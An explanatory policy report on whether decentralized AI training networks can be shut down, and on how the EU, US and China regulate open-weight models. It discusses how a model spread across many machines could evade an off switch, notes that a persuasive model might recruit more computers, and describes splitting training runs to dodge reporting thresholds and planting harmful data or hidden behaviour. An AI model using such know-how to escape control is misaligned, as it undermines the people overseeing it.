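Networks keep several copies of each piece of a model so that ordinary departures do no damage. Suppose a model has 7 stages with 15 machines on each, roughly like the network that trained Pluralis-8B. The model works as long as every stage has at least one machine. If each machine leaves with probability *q*, independently of the others, then

chance that the model still works = (1 − *q*¹⁵)⁷

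If half the machines leave, the chance is above 99.9%, and if 90% leave, it is still about 20%. It would be higher in a network that moved its remaining machines to wherever they were needed.

Pay makes machine owners less willing to leave a network. Suppose customers pay $10,000 a day, split equally among 100 machines, so each earns $100. If the owners of 50 machines leave because they think the model is dangerous, the remaining machines earn $200 each, provided the customers stay. The higher pay could also attract new participants. A warning that drives away customers would therefore do more to stop the model than one that reaches only machine owners.

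Long adds that a model good at influencing people might persuade them to contribute more computers, and argues that it wouldn't need to be self-aware to do this.

During training, outsiders might be able to stop a dangerous run by joining it and sending bad updates. Long thinks this could work if the network relies on deposits and spot checks, because a government could afford to lose the deposits. If the network could verify every update with little computation, the only option might be to physically disrupt communications. But if a government can sabotage a run in an emergency, so can anyone else with enough money. Bad updates also can't affect a finished model, because its weights no longer change.

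### Who can stop what

The table compares a network's model with the alternatives.

| | Who can stop it | What is left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model | The developer, or a government with power over the developer | The weights, on the developer's servers |
| Downloaded open weights | Each user or host, but only for its own copy | Everyone else's copies |
| Permissionless training run | Whoever controls payments, admission or the official copy; otherwise, enough participants acting together | Any copies that participants have kept |
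| Unextractable network model | Enough participants to leave at least one stage empty | Pieces that don't make a working model, unless someone has a full backup |

Anthropic's withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how quickly a government can stop a closed model. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department issued the order under its export controls. The government lifted the controls 18 days later, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

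A government can also use this power for poor reasons. Anthropic said the order gave no specific details of the security concern, and that the technique apparently behind it had revealed only minor software flaws that were already known. The company still thinks governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

Switching off a model doesn't destroy it. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that other countries may be unable to verify that a developer has deleted every copy. A leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Barnett concludes that governments should act before anyone trains a dangerous model. Barnett's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wants governments to be able to halt AI development.

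Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, are less worried about downloaded weights because anyone running a model on a large scale still needs a data centre. A government could end most large public services based on an open model by ordering data centres to stop hosting it, but this wouldn't stop a criminal group that needs only one copy.

Permissionless runs can have central controls too. In the run that produced Pluralis-8B, Avraham and colleagues used a central "Authorizer" to admit machines and assign them to stages. Once admitted, the machines checked one another's credentials directly. Turning off the Authorizer would have kept new machines out, but those already admitted could probably have continued training. Pluralis could still have stopped the run because it operated the first and last stages.

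In the Covenant-72B run, every peer had the whole model. Ending the payments might have stopped the training, but peers could have kept the latest version and run it themselves.

An unextractable model is easier to stop in one respect, because the owners of every machine on one stage could stop it by withdrawing them, provided the network couldn't refill that stage. Long writes that all participants must agree to withdraw their machines, but in the example above, withdrawing 15 of the 105 would be enough. The authorities would first have to find those 15, which would be hard if the network assigned machines at random without revealing which stage each one holds, as Long and colleagues propose.

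### Does shared training reduce other risks?

Long argues that Protocol Learning would still lower the overall risk from advanced AI, because the training recipe would be public, many people would share control, and nobody could modify the model privately.

A public recipe lets outsiders look for bad data and questionable design choices, which most companies don't allow. Long claims that publishing the recipe also removes all risk of hidden dangerous behaviour, whether planted or accidental. But researchers can know exactly what text a model was trained on without knowing what it learned, and they can't inspect unextractable weights to find out.

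In a permissionless run, even the recipe may be incomplete, because peers may add their own training text, as they could in the first Gauntlet run. A participant could have included harmful examples without anyone knowing. Publishing the full recipe also helps anyone who wants to train a similar model without safeguards.

Long expects shared control to weaken the race between AI companies, because contributors could build a better model together than any of them could alone. So far the networks are much too small to build such a model. Long acknowledges that large companies could join if the networks grew. Votes would be proportional to the computing power contributed, so if 10,000 people contributed one chip each and one company contributed 20,000, the company would have two-thirds of the votes.

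Existing networks are also very unequal. *Bittensor Protocol* measured who held the staked tokens that give participants influence in Bittensor's 64 subnets. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could form a majority. Miners' pay correlated more closely with their stake (roughly 0.5 to 0.8) than with validators' ratings of their work (0.1 to 0.3).

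These figures come from researchers at FLock.io, which has its own decentralized AI platform. The data end in February 2025, just before Bittensor changed how it divides rewards among subnets. The figures also describe wallets rather than people, and one person can own several wallets. The study also found that stake was less concentrated in larger and older subnets, which somewhat supports Long's hope that control will spread as networks grow.

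Control can take forms other than formal voting power. After Covenant AI accused Jacob Steeves of controlling the group that approves changes to Bittensor, he answered its other complaints but not that one, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

The strongest part of Long's case is the limit on private modification. Anyone with open weights can remove a model's refusals, whereas a participant in Protocol Learning would need the network's agreement. That protection depends on participants being unable to extract the weights, which nobody has demonstrated with a large model. It also depends on how participants vote, and they might approve a profitable but dangerous change because they earn more when the model attracts more customers. If every change needs a vote, the network may also be slow to fix a dangerous flaw.

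Long's hopes for shared control also conflict with the need for an off switch. A few founders who can stop the model have much of the power that Protocol Learning is supposed to spread, but if that power is spread among thousands of people, no small group can stop the model in an emergency. A network could let a minority pause the model, for example with 20% of the votes, and require a majority to restart it. A pause might then be possible within hours, but competitors could buy votes to disrupt the service.

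### Rules that depend on finding data centres

Some laws and proposals apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing. Regulators can enforce these rules fairly easily while developers train leading models in huge data centres, which are visible in satellite images and use a lot of electricity. Training across many smaller sites makes enforcement harder.

Kryś and colleagues distinguish between two ways of training a model across many computers. They call training distributed when one company coordinates several sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, and decentralised when many parties contribute computers without a central coordinator. A regulator knows who is responsible when one company is in charge, but in a network without a coordinator it may find many of the machines and still have nobody who can carry out an order to stop. In 2025, Kryś and colleagues found that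 no training network had yet become fully decentralised.

A developer could avoid reporting a large training run through "compute structuring", which means dividing the run among several cloud providers so that each part stays below the reporting threshold. The term comes from banking, where criminals split up deposits to avoid reports to the authorities. A single provider might see nothing unusual, so providers would need to share information to detect the whole run.

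In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), Rahman, who also works at MIRI, simulated such runs and concluded that a determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed training limit using only clusters too small to require registration. The simulation relies on experiments with much smaller networks, so its estimates for the largest models are very uncertain.

The policy researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz are less concerned. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they said that only about a dozen companies own enough computing power to train a leading model, even when they spread it over many sites. A government could monitor those companies' chip purchases. Heim and Pilz also expected the fibre-optic cables between sites to reveal a secret project, but cables are a less reliable sign now that new methods can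 work with much slower connections. Their point about purchases still holds, and Rahman agrees that a private company would find it hard to hide such large ones.

The most sceptical view comes from Mueller, a researcher quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) as calling AI computing "just distributed computing". Mueller argues that governing it would require control over all distributed computing, which is unrealistic. This argument is too strong for today's leading models, which need specialised chips that only a few factories make, but it could hold if better methods eventually let people train dangerous models on ordinary computers.

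### Duties on coordinators, hosts and chip owners

A government could require that anyone who admits participants, pays them or publishes the official copy of a model be able to halt the training run. Such a rule would have covered both Pluralis and Covenant AI. Open networks are easy to find because the instructions for joining have to be public. But a strict rule might encourage developers to move abroad or remove the coordinator.

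Hosts could check who their large customers are and share warnings about suspicious workloads. Kryś and colleagues support such checks but say work on them is progressing too slowly. Checks on cloud customers would also miss people who use their own chips.

For chip owners, Rahman recommends a registry that tracks who has AI chips and where they are. A chip could prove its rough location by answering a coded message from a server at a known place. Since no signal travels faster than light,

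greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply within 4 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 600 kilometres away. Today's chips don't have this feature, and manufacturers can't add it to many of those already in use, so it would take years to cover most chips.

The table gives Rahman's ratings of how well each measure would work against secret training. "Burden" means the burden on people who aren't breaking the rules.

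| Measure | Against private developers | Against states | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Registering clusters by memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Limiting internet speeds | High | Low | Extreme |

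Whistleblowers are more useful against a secret training run when it is spread across many sites, because it needs more staff. If each worker has an independent 1% chance of reporting the run, the chance of at least one report is 18% with 20 workers and 87% with 200. Whistleblowers would add little against a public network like Covenant AI's, which announced what it was doing. The government would instead need someone it could order to stop, so a duty on coordinators would help more.

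### How urgent the problem is

The No-Off Problem is for now less pressing than the problem of recalling open weights, because internet training runs are still far smaller than those behind leading models. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, so anyone who wants a powerful model that nobody can switch off can download one far more capable than Covenant-72B.

But the networks could become dangerous without matching the companies' computing power. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Kimi K2.5 took about 12 times as much computing to train as Covenant-72B. Even at a factor of 3, a training run the size of Covenant-72B's could produce a model as good as Kimi K2.5 a little over two years after Kimi's release, if the improvements worked equally well for training over the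 internet.

A network could also start with a strong open model and train it further. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, needs less communication between machines than pre-training. According to Epoch AI, Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way to create INTELLECT-2 from an existing model with 32 billion weights. However, Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from.

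The problem would become much more urgent if companies stopped publishing the weights of their best models. Networks might then become the main source of powerful models outside the companies' control, and more people would have a reason to join these networks and pay for them. An off switch would be easier to require before that happens, while most networks still have a coordinator who can build one.

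## How governments treat open weights

The European Union, the United States and China all let developers publish the weights of their models. As of December 2026, government policy affects open models mainly through paperwork, purchasing rules, chip supplies and subsidies.

### The European exemption

The EU's AI Act covers "general-purpose" models, which are roughly the same as foundation models. Article 53 gives their developers four duties:

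1. Keep technical documentation for regulators.
2. Give documentation to companies that build on the model.
3. Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
4. Publish a summary of the training content.

Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The Act requires less than the Open Source Initiative's definition, because the only information a developer must publish about the training data is the summary.

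The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain which licences qualify for the exemption. A developer loses it by barring commercial use or by requiring very large companies to ask for permission, as Meta does with Llama 3. A developer also loses it by charging for the model, but can sell optional services alongside a free download. Moonshot could therefore keep selling API access, but a licence that required hosts to share their revenue would probably disqualify its model.

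The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk". Their developers have all four duties and must also test for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can add models trained with fewer. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 58% of the threshold amount. Kimi K3 has nearly three times as many weights and is probably over the threshold.

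The open-source exemption gives developers little reason to open a model they would otherwise sell. Opening a model below the limit saves them the cost of some documentation, which is small compared with the income from a successful API, and opening one above it saves them nothing. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act through a "digital omnibus", mainly to delay the rules for high-risk uses of AI. The proposal left the exemption unchanged.

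### The American debate over a ban

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, compared the marginal risk of open weights with their benefits and found too little evidence for restrictions. The NTIA didn't rule out restrictions on later models, and recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and be ready to act.

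By 2026 the debate had moved from open weights in general to Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four measures that officials had considered in 2025:

- putting several Chinese developers on the Entity List
- publishing a security warning about them
- using supply-chain powers against their models
- letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches

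Officials who opposed more regulation blocked all four. Some of those officials had left by July 2026, when Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and the idea of a ban returned.

The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, a summary of New York Times reporting, adds two options to the list, sanctions and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. The Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for restrictions on national security grounds, while executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta worked against them. OpenAI told the newspaper that both open and closed models have a role. *AI Confusion*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, mentions a letter in which nearly 200 start-ups also objected, saying they couldn't absorb the cost of leading closed models.

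The administration then backed off "for now" and turned to making American models more competitive. Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it", which makes the decision sound more final than it was. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in July that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation.

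An Entity List designation might have less effect than either side expects. The list mainly restricts exports to a company, although Axios describes a designation as effectively cutting off American access. Zhipu was already on the list in July, when Hugging Face ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own servers. A ban on cloud hosting would affect more users, because few can run a leading model themselves.

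In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework under which companies can submit closed models for government testing before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework explicitly says it doesn't restrict open models after release. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House, thought this could help Chinese developers. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported a week later that the White House was preparing to bring powerful open-weight models into the testing. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) pointed out that the public couldn't check the terms because the White House had not released the framework.

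### What the House chairs want

On 20 November 2026, the chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party proposed narrower restrictions. Their report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), followed a seven-month investigation in which they obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which develops the coding tool Cursor.

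The chairs compare Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment. American carriers bought the equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs argue that Chinese models could be harder to find than the equipment, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product.

The comparison is weaker on removal, since the chairs themselves say that replacing a model can take months of work, whereas removing the equipment took years. A model that runs on an American company's own servers also doesn't need to stay connected to its Chinese developer. It could still contain hidden behaviour from training, and the chairs warn that ordinary tests may miss it.

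They also cite breaches at several South Korean banks in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The breaches are evidence that open models help criminals, but a rule about what American companies may install wouldn't have stopped the attacker.

The report makes 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists these among them:

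- start an American open-weight AI initiative
- set a standard for where models come from
- create an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product
- bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure
- test Chinese models systematically

The chairs can't impose any of this themselves. Congress or the administration would have to act.

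### Chips and the pace of releases

A rule that took effect the day before the chairs' report may do more to slow Chinese open models. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* that advanced AI chips now need a licence if used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips in other countries to get around import limits.

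The Business Times reported in November that, according to unnamed sources, Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. The current gap is about six months, since Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026 and Kimi K3 in July. Suppose each new model is three months behind the best closed one when it appears. Just before the next release, users would be about nine months behind if releases were six months apart and 15 months behind if they were a year apart, unless another developer published something better.

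The rule could also change what Moonshot does with its finished models. A developer without enough chips to serve all its customers loses fewer sales when other companies host its model. The shortage therefore reduces the revenue it gives up by publishing the weights, and makes a revenue-sharing licence more attractive.

Openness also helps Chinese developers cope with a shortage of computing power. A US congressional commission on China, quoted in The News' *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead*, concluded that the country's open ecosystem lets it innovate "close to the frontier despite significant compute constraints". But developers would have fewer results to share if chip limits became tight enough to stop their experiments altogether.

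### China's support for open models

China's government promotes open models. In its August 2025 opinions on the "AI Plus" initiative, the State Council, China's cabinet, called for open-source projects with international influence. It also encouraged universities to give students credit for open-source contributions and count them in teachers' evaluations. These rewards go to individuals, including people whose employers have nothing to sell.

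Chinese AI companies also receive state support. The House Homeland Security Committee points to state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing, and argues that China is using cheap open models to make other countries dependent on it. The chairs quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described such a strategy. But private investors also fund these companies, which would have commercial reasons to publish weights even without any state policy.

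China's main rules for generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They exclude organisations that develop models without offering such a service, so publishing weights does not in itself require approval under them. A company that runs a public chatbot on its open model must follow the rules on content and security.

The policy could still change. The chairs say Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. A developer can block foreign customers from an API but can't keep a public download inside one country, so a strict limit would mean keeping the weights private. Users abroad would then have to rely on the versions they already had.

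### How a definition of "open" changes decisions

A government that rewards openness has to decide how open a model must be to qualify. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) studies this choice as a game between a "generalist", which owns a general-purpose model, and a "specialist", which fine-tunes it for a particular use.

The regulator first sets an openness threshold between 0 and 1 and a penalty for models below it. The penalty can be the cost of the legal duties that open models avoid. The game then has three steps:

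1. The two companies agree on the generalist's share of the revenue from a closed model, *δ*.
2. The generalist chooses how open to make the model.
3. The specialist decides how much to improve it.

The generalist gives up more of its agreed share as it opens the model, and gets a small benefit to its reputation instead. Openness also makes fine-tuning cheaper. With *c* as the running cost per unit of quality, the specialist's best choice is

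improvement = openness × (1 − *δ* × (1 − openness) − *c* × openness) ÷ 2

If openness is 0.5, *δ* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.01, the improvement is about 0.15. That more than doubles the quality of a model that starts at 0.1, but adds only 15% to one that starts at 1.

The table applies the paper's formulas to a weak and a strong model. The results without a penalty come from the paper, and the others are calculations with the same costs and bargaining rule. Payoffs are in the paper's abstract units.

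| Starting quality | Threshold | Penalty | Generalist's choice | Generalist's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | None | None | Closed | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | Half open | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 1 | None | None | Closed | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Closed | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Half open | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | No release | 0 | 0 |

With the weak model, regulation helps both companies. The specialist improves the model enough to make up for the generalist's costs, and the generalist negotiates a larger share of the revenue. Without the penalty, the generalist would take that larger share and still keep the model closed, so the two companies can't reach this outcome by themselves.

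With the strong model, a moderate penalty hurts both the generalist and the specialist without getting the model opened. The generalist pays the penalty, and the new revenue split passes half the cost on to the specialist. A larger penalty makes the generalist open the model, which benefits the specialist at the generalist's expense. If the regulator combines a high penalty with a demand for full openness, the generalist withdraws the model and nobody gains.

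Qiu and colleagues conclude that regulators should adjust the penalty to a model's quality and avoid thresholds that developers will never try to meet. Above the EU's systemic-risk limit, however, open and closed models have the same duties, so the penalty no longer depends on openness and can't influence the choice between open and closed release.

The results depend heavily on the assumption that the cost of openness equals starting quality × openness. Opening the strong model halfway costs 0.5, about as much as the generalist earns by keeping it closed. The cost is meant to cover documentation, release and managing safety risks, but a developer that simply uploads its weights spends very little on these. The game therefore probably overstates the penalty needed to make such a developer open a strong model.

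The game also has only one generalist, so no competing model can push it towards openness. Xu and colleagues' openness trap depends on a rival developer, so this game can't show whether it would occur. The game treats openness as a single number, assumes that more openness and higher quality are generally good, and leaves out misuse. Regulators can use it to learn how a badly chosen rule might fail, but not to work out the right penalty.

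### Rewarding release with legal relief

Some American lawmakers want an exemption similar to Europe's. A bill from the Democrat Donald Beyer, with two Republicans among its three cosponsors, would require developers of foundation models to disclose information about them. Legisletter's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) says the bill would exempt fully open-source models, and that the definition of that term is likely to be disputed. If the exemption required public training data, Kimi and Ergo wouldn't qualify.

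An exemption requires little from the government and spares small projects work they may not have the resources to do. Critics worry that developers will claim it while keeping important design decisions secret. The exemption also removes duties from a model because of its licence, which doesn't indicate how dangerous the model is. The EU addresses this by ending the exemption for the most powerful models, but that gives their developers no extra reason to open them.

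A larger reward might persuade the developers of leading closed models to release open weights. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes letting AI companies cooperate on security and distillation without the risk of an antitrust case. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. The companies already want this protection, so they might accept the deal. But they would have an incentive to publish the weakest models that satisfied it, and the government would have to redefine "capable" each time the leading models improved.

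### Rules for government buyers

Procurement rules let a government discourage certain models without banning them for everyone. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies argues that companies will ignore security to save money unless someone intervenes. A rule for federal contractors would reach many large companies.

The rule would cost Moonshot little in direct sales, because contractors that download Kimi pay Moonshot nothing. American developers of open models would gain more, since some of their customers could no longer choose the free Chinese alternative. The government would have to decide whether the rule covers models like Harvey's legal model, which started as Kimi K3 but has had a lot of further training in the United States.

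Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) argues for testing every model, American or Chinese, for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and allowing it on the market only if it passes. This would address the danger more directly than a rule based on country of origin. The testing requirement would be hard to enforce against private copies, but large hosts would probably comply. A developer that cared about American customers and expected its model to fail would have a reason to improve its safeguards before release.

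### Paying for the computing

Public computing power helps with training costs, the hardest part of an open model to fund. At the speed and rental price used earlier (400 trillion operations a second and $4 per chip-hour), the final training run of Kimi K2.5 would cost about $16 million. If that run used 20% of the model's total computing, as in Lambert's estimates, the total would be about $80 million. A government could afford that, but it would have to pay again for each new generation, and a model at the late-2026 frontier would cost more.

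Nvidia, Microsoft and the other signatories of the Open Weights Letter want more computing power for start-ups and researchers. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States should make safer open models a national priority, or it will leave the field to China. A House subcommittee took a small step in this direction on 1 September by approving the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026). The Act would direct the Commerce Department to identify barriers to the use of American open models and to coordinate with companies.

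The usual objection to public funding is that officials will choose the wrong projects or subsidise companies that didn't need help. Public money also doesn't make models safer unless it comes with conditions. A government that pays for the chips can require filtered training data and worst-case testing before release.

### Making someone pay for harm

Liability gives developers and hosts a reason to consider the people a model might hurt. In 2024, California's legislature passed a liability bill, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. The bill would have let the state sue the developer of a very large model if the developer neglected its safety duties and the model then caused severe harm. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. Meta and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it, partly because it would have held developers of open weights responsible for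 versions they didn't control.

EU member states must put a new product liability directive into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product, so people can claim compensation when a defect injures them or damages their property. Free and open-source software is excluded if its supplier isn't acting commercially. This protects a volunteer project, but a company that publishes weights to attract paying customers may have a harder time claiming the exclusion. A manufacturer that puts a free model into its own product can be liable for harm caused by defects in that product.

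Liability works poorly when the possible harm exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose that releasing a model's weights would earn its developer $50 million but carries a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million, so a developer that had to pay for all of it would keep the weights private. A developer worth $1 billion can lose only $1 billion, so its expected cost is $10 million and it would release them. Compulsory insurance could make the developer pay for the full expected damage, if insurers could estimate the risk.

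Courts would also have to work out which model a criminal used and whether it made a difference, and then enforce any judgment against a developer that might be in another country. Hosts are easier to reach, which may be why American officials considered making them liable for Chinese models in 2025. Such a rule would push hosts to run checks that RUSI found missing from their published documentation. It might also make them drop open models that are no more dangerous than the closed models they replaced.
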